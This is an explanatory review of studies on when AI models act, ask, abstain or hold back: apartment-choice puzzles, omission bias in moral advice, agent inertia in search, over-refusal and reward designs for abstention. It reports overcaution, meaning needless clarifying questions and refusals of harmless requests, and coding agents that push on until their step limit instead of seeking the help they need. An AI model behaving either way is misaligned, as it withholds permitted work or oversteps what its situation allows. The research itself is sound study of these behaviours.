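In one example, four people must choose one of four apartments to share. Each person ranks the apartments from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and the group has agreed to choose the apartment whose worst rank from any person is best.

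| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Resident 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Resident 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Resident 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Worst rank | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With complete information, the group should choose A. Suppose the model does not know whether Resident 1 prefers A or C. If Resident 1 prefers A, their ranks for A and C swap, but A's worst rank is still 3 and C's is still 4. The answer is A either way, so the model should choose A without asking.

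Now suppose the model is told that Resident 1 prefers C to A, but not whether Resident 1 prefers A or B. If Resident 1 prefers B, A's worst rank becomes 4 and B's becomes 3, so the group should choose B. The model can't justify an answer until it asks which of the two Resident 1 prefers.

The general rule is to list the acceptable actions under each possibility and look for one that appears in every list. In the example, the lists are

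{A} and {A}, which share A

{A} and {B}, which share nothing

If the lists share an action, the model should take it; otherwise, it should ask about preferences. If no apartment meets the group's requirements, for instance because the rent limit is too low, asking about preferences can't help. The model should instead propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements, which the researchers call relaxing them.

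They compared the models on 2,160 pairs of such problems, about apartments, meetings, allocating objects and matching two groups of people. Each pair contains a problem in which the model should act and one in which it should ask or relax. A program computes the correct answers exactly, so no judge model is needed. The models had no tools and answered each problem in a single message.

| Model | Wrong when it should act | Wrong when it should ask or relax | Both decisions right |
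|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.0% | 0.8% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 5.7% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.7% | 3.8% | 76.4% |

GPT-6 Astra made 321 errors, 303 of them on problems where it should have acted. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them on such problems. These models rarely missed a real obstacle, but they often wrongly identified one when a justified action was already available.

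This is the opposite of the pattern in *AgentAbstain*. Gemini 3.1 Pro took both tests and leaned toward acting on the agent tasks and toward intervening on the puzzles, so the same model can make opposite mistakes in different settings. The format may explain some of the difference. The puzzle prompts offer four kinds of response, and three of them are interventions (asking about a preference, asking about the group's goal, or relaxing a requirement), so a model that picked one at random would intervene 75% of the time. The puzzles also take some calculation, while the agent tasks often require noticing a detail that is easy to ignore.

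Li and colleagues reduced these errors by specifying exactly what each response had to contain. On a sample of 1,080 pairs, this raised the share with both decisions right from 85.7% to 89.2% for Astra and from 74.1% to 81.7% for Claude. When the prompt also required supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possibility, the share rose to 95.2% for Astra and 88.7% for Claude. Writing out the evidence makes it easier to see that the missing fact would not change the best action. If the needless questions had come only from a preference for asking, this step should have made less difference. Many of them therefore look like belief errors about whether a question was necessary.

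## Cases in which models prefer inaction

In the apartment puzzles, models often asked a question when they already had enough information to act. Other tests have also found models holding back or resisting change, but these tests measure different habits, and a model can have one without the others. Omission bias is judging harm caused by action as worse than equal harm caused by inaction. Status quo bias in choice is favoring an option because it is labeled "current". Inertia is sticking to one's own earlier choice, and over-refusal is declining harmless requests.

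### Advice on moral dilemmas

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of omission bias in language models. The first experiment presented 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide, to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models recommended inaction more often than the people did.

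A refusal to act can also come from following a moral rule. Baron and Goodwin (2020) explain in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* that acting in a standard dilemma means causing some harm to prevent a greater one, so anyone who follows a rule against causing harm will choose inaction. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models favored inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so rules do not seem to explain their answers.

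The models showed a similar pattern on questions about helping others, such as whether to stay in a job that you hate but that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

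### Inaction or the word "no"

A model that answers "no" to "Should I act?" may be biased toward inaction or just toward the word "no". To separate the two, Cheung and colleagues reworded the questions in a second experiment, with 474 people. 404 Media gives the example of someone whose roommate has a serious problem during an important call, who could ask "Do I leave the meeting to help?" or "Do I stay in the meeting rather than help?" A model biased toward inaction answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. If the bias is toward the word "no", the model answers "no" to both, which means staying in the first case and leaving in the second.

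Suppose a model recommends inaction 80% of the time when "no" means inaction and 60% of the time when "yes" means inaction. The average, 70%, measures its preference for inaction, and the 20-point gap comes from its preference for answering "no".

The models had both preferences. In a third experiment, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, the gap between wordings was 4.6 points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

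Rewording does not rule out good reasons for inaction, since staying in the meeting may be the better choice. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing what happens if nobody intervenes. In one version of a dilemma, a friend will kill a badly injured deer only if you say so. In the other, the friend will kill it unless you intervene. If a model advises inaction both times, the deer suffers in the first version and dies quickly in the second, so no consistent view about whether the deer should be killed can explain the advice. Advising action both times is also inconsistent, but in favor of action.

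Lee and colleagues gave 218 such pairs to 13 models. These are six of the results:

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% |

A model that answered at random would score 25% in both columns, so a difference between them suggests a preference. Ten of the 13 models leaned toward inaction. Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly leaned toward action, while the differences for Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o are about six pairs each and could be chance. GPT-4o's nearly balanced result is surprising because it was one of the four models in the 2025 study. That study used different dilemmas and prompts, and either difference could have affected the result.

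The rates of inaction would be lower on a broader set of dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when it played five kinds of moral philosopher. On average, eight of the models chose inaction both times in 30% of the selected pairs, but in about 17% of pairs drawn at random from the full pool.

In all of these pairs, "no" means inaction, so a preference for the word would look the same as omission bias. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models on 20 dilemmas, varying the direction of the question, the order of the answers and their labels. With extended reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly toward the word "no" (−0.70 on a scale from −1 to +1) and somewhat toward whichever answer came last (−0.21). When the answers had neutral labels such as A and B, it had almost no preference between affirming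 and rejecting what the question proposed. Much of its apparent omission bias could therefore be a preference for the word "no".

GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, had almost no preference between "yes" and "no" with reasoning off, but it leaned toward affirming whatever the question proposed (+0.42). So not all current models prefer "no", which fits the mixed answer-word preferences found outside moral questions.

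### How prompts and training change the advice

The preference for inaction can disappear when a model reasons before it answers. When Lee and colleagues asked eight models to think step by step, the average share of pairs in which the models advised inaction both times fell from 30.0% to 14.0%, while the share in which they advised action both times rose from 6.2% to 14.3%. Their inconsistent advice was then split about evenly between action and inaction. Consistent advice rose only from 64% to 72% of pairs.

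Some models reversed their preference, which the average does not show. Gemma 3 27B originally chose inaction both times in 29.8% of pairs and action both times in 4.6%. With step-by-step reasoning, it chose inaction both times in 3.7% and action both times in 23.4%.

Another prompt asked for a tentative answer, the best case against it and then a final answer. This raised the average share of cases in which models chose inaction both times to 40.4%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model whose first answer favors inaction may use the later steps to justify it.

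The preference for inaction seems to come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In a fourth experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version was strongly biased toward inaction and toward answering "no". The version without this training was not, and neither was Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. However, Shi and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B already leaned toward calling tools before it was trained to follow instructions. A model could therefore learn to favor tools in its first stage of training and to advise inaction in a later one, although nobody has traced both tendencies in the same model.

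### Options labeled as current

A simple test for status quo bias in choice is to change which option is described as the current one. Suppose a manager asks a model to choose between two suppliers, A and B. One version of the question calls A the current supplier, and the other calls B the current supplier, with everything else the same. If the model picks A 70% of the time in the first version and 50% in the second, the change in label shifts its choices by 20 percentage points toward the current supplier. The first version alone wouldn't show this bias, because the model might pick A 70% of the time just because A is the better supplier.

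Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, including this one. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the detail meant to trigger a bias, then had GPT-4o fill in the particulars of 200 management decisions, such as whether a drug should go into its next trial. They found each bias in at least some models.

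*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran tests from this collection on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The triggers moved the average answer by 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. These results pool status quo bias with anchoring, sunk costs and neglect of base rates, so the shift could be nonzero even if the label "current" had no effect. Prompts meant to reduce these four biases made the answers slightly worse.

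In Jhang's November 2026 study, the newest evidence, swapping the label had no confirmed effect. A small effect could have gone undetected, but the evidence for status quo bias in current models is much weaker than the evidence for omission bias in older ones.

### Sticking to an earlier choice

*From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether research agents abandon a failed search. These agents search the web, read short summaries of the results and decide which pages to open. In 245 test cases, the results were clearly irrelevant, so the right step was to search again with a better query. Each model saw the same results once as the outcome of its own search and once as information from elsewhere.

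| Model | Searched again, own search | Searched again, outside information |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.8% | 81.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.1% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 26.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.4% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 25.3% |
| NIS-8B | 66.9% | 68.6% |

The six general-purpose models were 14 to 39 points worse at rejecting irrelevant results from their own searches than results from elsewhere. In another 209 cases, where opening a page was right, they did slightly better after their own searches. GPT-4.1 opened a page in 97.6% of those cases, compared with 85.7% when the results came from elsewhere. That 12-point gain is much smaller than its 39-point loss on irrelevant results, so treating the search as its own made its judgment worse overall.

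Zhang and colleagues interpret this as attachment to the model's own action, but a simpler habit could produce the same result. Agents usually open a page after a search, so a search in their history may prompt that step however good the query was. The test also records only the agent's next action, so it can't distinguish an agent that misjudges the results from one that correctly classifies them as useless but opens a page anyway.

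NIS-8B is a small model that Zhang and colleagues trained to resist inertia. They started with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and first trained it on examples of correct decisions. They then used reinforcement learning, in which each exercise began just after the model's own first search and covered only its next step. The reward was

0.1 × (correct format) + 0.9 × (correct action)

NIS-8B's two scores on irrelevant results differed by only 1.6 points. The comparison has no figures for Qwen3-8B before this training, so we can't tell how much of a gap the training removed. The training examples also followed the benchmark's design, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of plans. When opening a page was right, NIS-8B did so in 97.6% of cases after its own search and 91.9% otherwise, so some of the habit may remain.

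Persisting in a plan can mean acting. Both choices in this test are actions, since the agent either opens a page or runs another search. A coding agent halfway through an unnecessary repair would show inertia by finishing it instead of stopping and doing nothing more. Inertia therefore adds to action bias when the plan is to act, and favors inaction only when the agent has already decided to wait.

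### Refusing to answer

A model that refuses a request does none of the work, usually because the request seems harmful, not because the model thinks nothing needs doing. When a model refuses a harmless request, it often wrongly believes the request is dangerous.

Refusing to answer is also different from advising inaction. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 answers from each of two models to two dilemmas about a runaway trolley. o1-mini almost always (99.2%) advised pulling a lever to divert the trolley. Asked whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop it, o1-mini advised pushing him in 40.1% of its answers and declined to answer in 33.1%. On the same question, GPT-4o declined in only 1.8% of its answers and advised against pushing in 89.0%. Counting only refusals would make GPT-4o look less cautious than o1-mini, although GPT-4o never advised pushing the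 man.

In Huang's 2026 tests, 2 of the 20 dilemmas, both about veterinary care, led some companies' models to refuse, so his main analysis uses the other 18. When he let models answer in their own words, two judge models agreed that 97.5% of the 23,035 responses committed to one course of action. Current models will therefore usually take a side in a moral dilemma, but these figures provide little evidence about refusals of other harmless requests, such as questions about medicines or computer security.

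### The direction depends on the setting

| Setting | What models tend to favor |
|---|---|
| A moral verdict | Inaction in most models tested, but some prompts reverse this |
| An option labeled as current | No confirmed preference in the newest test |
| An agent's own plan | Continuing, even if that means more action |
| An assigned task | Acting, with exceptions |

Claude Opus 4.7 was an exception on assigned tasks, with higher accuracy when it should have held back than when it should have acted. Coding agents also left most half-fixed bugs alone.

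Some of these differences appear within a single model in a single study. Gemma 3 27B switched from favoring inaction to favoring action when the prompt asked for reasoning. In FixedBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mistakenly edited repaired code and mistakenly left half-fixed code alone under the same instruction.

The contrast between cautious moral advice and overactive agents comes from comparing separate studies. GPT-4o offers the most direct comparison. It was among the models that favored inaction in the 2025 moral dilemmas, but in *AgentAbstain* it erred mostly by acting when it should have held back. In the dilemmas, GPT-4o judged what a person should do, while in the agent tasks it had tools and an instruction to use them. The studies also used different prompts and scoring, so the change in setting may not fully explain the difference in results.

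## Training agents to treat doing nothing as a valid choice

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and behavior that scores well becomes more likely. The usual score for a coding task is whether the patch passes the tests. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowing When to Stop* that this kind of training produces agents that don't give up when they should. They gave agents repair tasks with an obstacle that only a person could remove, such as a read-only source folder. In 98.6% of the runs, the agent collected enough evidence to show that it needed outside help, but in about a third it carried on until its 80 steps ran out. Chen and colleagues did not train any models, so the link to training is a hypothesis, though a plausible one because the usual score doesn't reward an agent for holding back.

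### When acting pays

Let q be the probability that a task needs an action. Suppose the agent's score depends on what it does and on whether there was a need:

| | Action needed | No action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | 1 | −c |
| Agent holds back | −m | r |

The expected score is q − (1 − q)c for acting and (1 − q)r − qm for holding back. Acting is better when

q(1 + m) > (1 − q)(c + r)

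which rearranges to

q > (c + r) / (1 + m + c + r)

| Cost of a needless action (c) | Reward for correct inaction (r) | Cost of a missed need (m) | Act only if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.29 |

In the first row, acting can gain a point and never lose one, so editing the code gives a higher expected reward even when the chance of a real bug is one in a thousand. An agent trained on this reward will tend to act every time.

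A reward for passing tests has the same flaw, even if the developer adds tasks in which the bug has already been fixed. The repaired code passes whether the agent leaves it alone or makes a harmless edit, so both choices earn 1 point. In the notation above, r = 1 and c = −1, and the threshold is again zero. The developer therefore has to change the reward as well as the tasks.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) penalizes agents for unnecessary tool calls, such as searching the web to solve a math problem. A second model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether each call was necessary, and the agent loses 0.5 points for each one that was not. If a necessary call always leads to a right answer, and skipping it always leads to a wrong one, a call raises the expected score only when the chance that it is necessary exceeds 0.5 / 1.5, or one in three. *PRISM* (2026) applies similar reasoning to assistants that offer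 help unasked. The threshold for speaking up depends on how heavily false alarms and missed needs are weighted, and the same weights shape the training.

### Tasks that always need a change

If every training task needs a change, c and r have no effect, because they apply only when no change is needed. The agent can also learn that q is close to 1, and this belief may outweigh strong evidence that nothing needs doing.

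Suppose an agent tries to reproduce a reported bug and fails. This happens with 5% of real bugs, because the agent set up the test wrongly, and with 90% of bugs that somebody has already fixed. If half of all reports are out of date, the chance that the bug is real is

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 5%

If training has led the agent to expect only 1% of reports to be out of date, it will instead conclude

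(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.90) = 85%

and start editing. This could explain why telling agents in FixedBench to reproduce the bug did not make them edit less, although Gloaguen and colleagues did not test the explanation.

A small number of examples can shift such expectations. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), researchers trained agents that operate a computer and measured how often they avoided carrying out an attack. Agents trained only to complete tasks avoided 6.7% of attacks, while those trained on a fuller mix of examples avoided 66.3%. Removing 81 examples of explicit refusals from that mix lowered the figure to 13.0%. These examples concern dangerous work rather than unnecessary work, and the measure also counts an attack as avoided if the agent accidentally failed to complete it.

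### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Models that answer questions face a similar problem when a question has no answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions. In one, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. Others are math problems from which the researchers deleted necessary information.

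Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models from which developers had made them. They were worse at abstaining even on math and science, which their reasoning training had emphasized. Giving one of them, s1.1, more room to reason made its answers to ordinary questions more accurate but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse.

The cause is easier to study in the Tülu 3 models, because their developers released a version after each stage of training. Early stages improved abstention on most kinds of question but not on those with missing context, which Kirichenko and colleagues suspect were rare in the training data. Abstention then declined during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

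Some of these failures look like choice errors. The models expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognize when a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. The written doubts are weaker evidence in s1.1's case, because its training encouraged it to stop and criticize its work whether or not anything was wrong.

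The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and declining to answer is different from leaving code alone. The harm may come from rewarding only correct answers, which again gives a model no credit for holding back, rather than from reasoning itself. In the tests of small tool-using models, Qwen3.5-4B asked for missing details more often when it reasoned first.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, changed that reward. In their method, Reinforced Hesitation, a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. This is the earlier formula with c = λ and with r and m both zero, except that q is now the chance that the answer is right. The model should answer only if

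q > λ / (1 + λ)

which is 50% for λ = 1 and 91% for λ = 10.

They first tried stating the penalty in the prompt. Eleven leading models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even with a penalty of 100 points per wrong answer. A model that is right 90% of the time and never abstains would average 0.9 − 100 × 0.1 = −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstained would score zero. In FixedBench, by contrast, one line allowing the agent to make no change greatly reduced needless edits. That line named a condition the agent could check, whereas a model must judge its own reliability to act on a penalty.

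Training worked much better than prompting. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, it abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, and wrong answers fell below 2%, though the rate for a penalty of 1 may be closer to 3%, based on other figures in the paper.

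They also trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition math. The last two columns of this table apply two penalties to the published results, in points per 100 questions:

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lost one correct answer per hundred questions. A penalty of 10 avoided about nine errors per hundred questions but lost about 26 correct answers, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful. When a single model was given the penalty in its prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points for separately trained models. A company for which the harm from errors varies from task to task therefore could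 not yet rely on one model to adapt.

Every puzzle and math problem in Reinforced Hesitation had an answer, so the models learned to recognize when they were likely to fail, not when there was nothing to do. An agent given an outdated bug report needs to conclude, often confidently, that the code is fine. This training could make the agent cautious about difficult bugs without making it better at recognizing fixed ones.

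### Filtering repairs at Google

A company can also add filters to an agent without retraining it. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes two for an agent that repairs bugs at Google. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the bug report and estimates how likely the agent is to succeed. The system skips the bug if the estimate is below 50%. After the agent has written a patch, another model describes what a correct fix would do and judges the patch against that description. Human reviewers see only the patches that pass.

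The researchers tested the filter on 174 bugs that people had reported:

| Stage | Bugs left | Success rate of a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 174 | 11% |
| After the first model | 39 | about 21% |
| After both models, moderate setting | 25 | 35% |
| After both models, strict setting | 12 | 53% |

The filter greatly reduces the time reviewers waste, but it discards many bugs that the agent could have fixed. Given 20 attempts at each bug, the agent fixed about 47 of the 174 at least once. The published rates imply that only about 17 of those 47 got past the first model.

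Cambronero and colleagues assume that someone has already established that every bug needs a code change. The first model never sees the code, so it can't tell whether a bug is already gone. It favors clear reports that point to a simple, local fix, and an outdated report can easily fit that description. In the formula's terms, the filter estimates the chance of success but assumes that a change is needed.

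### Training a model to keep its answer

In one study, researchers directly rewarded a model for not acting. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) studies groups of 2 to 17 players in a game called Group Binary Search. Each player submits a number without seeing the others', and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, all players learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in half the games also by how much. They can then change or keep their numbers, for up to 15 rounds.

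A player's best move is often to keep the same number. Suppose five players' numbers add up to 10 less than the target. If each player adds 10, the total rises by 50 and overshoots the target by 40. They win if one player adds 10 and the other four keep their numbers.

Maini and colleagues compared four models with earlier data from human groups. These are the average numbers of rounds when players knew the size of the error and the models reasoned step by step, with unsolved games counted as 15:

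| Group size | People | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| 4–7 | 8.7 | 8.1 | 13.7 | 14.6 |
| 10–17 | 11.1 | 12.9 | 15.0 | 14.8 |

Models changed their numbers far more often than people did. In many model groups, all or nearly all players changed after the first round, and the rate stayed high as the total approached the target, whereas it fell sharply in human groups, especially larger ones. No model kept one number for a whole game, while 4% of people did in small groups, 12% in medium ones and 19% in large ones. Model groups also overcorrected, moving the total by an average of 1.39 points for each point of error, compared with 0.77 for human groups.

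Frequent changes were not always harmful. When players learned only the direction of the error, DeepSeek-V3 needed 6.7 rounds in small groups, compared with 9.3 for people, even though the models changed their numbers more. A high rate of change is therefore weak evidence of a mistake unless the group also does badly.

The researchers then trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates several responses to the same prompt and favors those with above-average rewards. Keeping the previous number earned 1 point if a separate model judged the reasoning sound, and changing it always earned zero. The reward did not depend on whether the group got closer to the target, so the best strategy was never to change the number.

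The model learned this strategy. It almost never kept its number before training and nearly always did by the end. Versions saved partway through training often solved the most games in the fewest rounds. This makes sense because a group in which nobody ever changes can win only if its first guess is right. Maini and colleagues tested the trained versions only on new instances of the same game, averaging each result over 15 games, so they have no evidence that the training transferred to other tasks, such as deciding whether working code needs an edit.

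### Training on matched pairs

A developer can instead train on matched pairs of tasks, like those that Liu and colleagues used for testing. The clearest test comes from image editing. In *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models impossible requests, such as drying out the third pond from the left in a picture with one pond. The model should explain the problem and decline. The researchers built 38,224 pairs of possible and impossible requests and trained a model on them. As a control, they trained the same starting model for the same number of steps on the possible requests alone.

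| Model | Declined impossible edits | Completed possible edits |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.4% | 68.4% |
| Trained on possible edits only | 0.3% | 72.0% |
| Trained on pairs | 93.0% | 74.3% |

The model trained on pairs wrongly declined only 0.8% of the possible edits. Given the control, the difference must come from the impossible requests. The explanations in the training examples also helped. When Shi and colleagues replaced them with generic refusals, the model declined 80.1% of impossible edits and completed only 66.3% of possible ones.

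An impossible edit is still different from an unnecessary one. The test also closely resembled the training data, with the same seven kinds of request. The same two language models had drafted most of the impossible requests in both sets, so the trained model may partly have learned to recognize those models' style.

Training for tool use is closer to what agents do. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, created training examples in which a model has to choose between calling a tool, asking a question and responding that it cannot help. Training on preferences between good and bad responses improved these decisions considerably more than ordinary fine-tuning.

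In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on the *When2Call* examples. They compared plain reinforcement learning, which rewards correct decisions, with their own method, TRUST. TRUST gives a larger reward when the model also assigns a much higher probability to the correct response than to a wrong one.

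| Training | Unsupported tool calls | Unjustified direct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 17.1% | 69.4% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 5.7% | 24.8% | 72.5% |
| TRUST | 17.8% | 5.1% | 80.8% |

Plain reinforcement learning almost eliminated unsupported calls, but the model more often answered directly when it should not have. It also became overconfident, with low uncertainty in 70% of its wrong decisions, up from 35%.

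Results on another benchmark, BFCL-V4, suggest some transfer. Accuracy when the available tools were irrelevant rose from 79.2% to 82.4% with plain reinforcement learning and to 84.8% with TRUST. But plain reinforcement learning cut the score on multi-turn conversations from 52.0% to 22.8%, while with TRUST it fell only to 49.6%. Training on isolated decisions about when to act can evidently make an agent worse at longer tasks.

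### How the training can go wrong

A penalty for mistakes can make a model stop trying. With a penalty of λ = 20, the puzzle-solving model of Mohamadi and colleagues ended up abstaining on every puzzle, which scores zero, even though their λ = 10 model would have scored 0.56 points per puzzle under the λ = 20 scoring. Abstaining probably scored better early in training, when most answers were wrong, and a model that has stopped answering gets no feedback showing that answering would now score higher. The λ = 10 run almost failed in the same way. Its abstention rate on easy puzzles reached 97% around step 80 before falling to 10% by step 300.

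Penalizing an agent for missed needs gives it less reason to do nothing. With c = 20 and r = m = 0, the agent should act only when the probability that action is needed is above about 95%. Raising m, the penalty for a missed need, to 4 lowers that threshold to 20 / 25 = 80%.

An agent can also learn to recognize the format of the no-action tasks. In the main FixedBench runs, the fix was the latest entry in the project's history. An agent trained on such cases could score well by stopping whenever the latest entry mentions the reported bug, but it would then abandon half-fixed bugs, which also have a recent patch. Varying the examples makes such shortcuts less useful. *ASTRA* (2026), a study of training for tool use, reports that adding irrelevant tools helped agents learn which tools to ignore, and recommends tools ranging from nearly suitable to obviously unrelated.

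The training method may matter as well. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) damaged working functions in small, known ways and trained models to repair them with as few changes as possible. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates correct repairs, overfitted to the kinds of damage in the training set, while reinforcement learning generalized better to new kinds. Repairs by the model trained with reinforcement learning passed the tests 78% of the time, with an average excess edit of about 5% of the function. But every function needed repair, so the training included no code that an agent should leave alone.

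Finally, the share of no-action tasks in training may differ from the share in use. Suppose half of the training reports are out of date, and an agent correctly learns to give certain evidence a 30% chance of a real bug. At a company where 95% of reports are about real bugs, the same evidence should lead to a much higher estimate. The odds in favor of a real bug are 19 times as high as in training, so the agent's odds of 0.3 / 0.7 become

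19 × 0.43 = 8.1

which is a probability of 89%. With a threshold of 50%, the agent would leave the code alone when it should repair it. A developer who knows both shares can correct the agent's stated probabilities in this way, provided the evidence means the same thing in both places.

When few requests are impossible, even a low rate of false refusals can make a large share of a model's refusals wrong. If 2% of 10,000 image edits are impossible, a model with the rates that Shi and colleagues measured would correctly decline 186 of them and wrongly decline 78 possible edits. About 30% of its refusals would be mistakes, although it looked nearly perfect on a balanced test.

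### What a convincing result would need

None of these studies trained a coding agent on bugs that had already been fixed. A convincing study would use matched pairs, such as the same bug report with the broken code and with the repaired code, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly, as Liu and colleagues do. Researchers would also have to check that each pair is labeled correctly. *HERA* (2026), which pairs possible and impossible agent tasks, looks for other permitted ways to complete each supposedly impossible task, because a model's failure does not prove that the task is impossible. For repaired code, the equivalent check is to confirm that the reported bug is completely gone.

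The agent should then be tested on reasons for inaction that were absent from its training. For an agent trained on outdated bug reports, new reports from the same projects would be a weak test. A better test would be an invoice that a colleague has already paid or an alert that has already cleared. The search model that researchers trained to resist inertia has not been tested this way.

Testing the agent on half-fixed bugs would show whether it had just become passive. In FixedBench, telling agents they could leave the code unchanged reduced edits to both half-fixed and correct code. A successful method would reduce edits to correct code without reducing edits to half-fixed code.

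After investigating a report and before editing, the agent should also state a calibrated probability that the code needs a change. If it gives about 20% to each of 200 reports, about 20% of them should need a change, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Developers could train these estimates with a proper scoring rule, as they do for forecasting models.

The stated probabilities would also help separate belief errors from choice errors, because an agent with accurate estimates may still edit when its estimate is below the threshold. Researchers could then change the values of c, r and m in the instructions and see whether the agent's behavior changes as it should. An agent that states a probability of 60% should edit the code when c, r and m are all 1, but leave it alone when c rises to 3.
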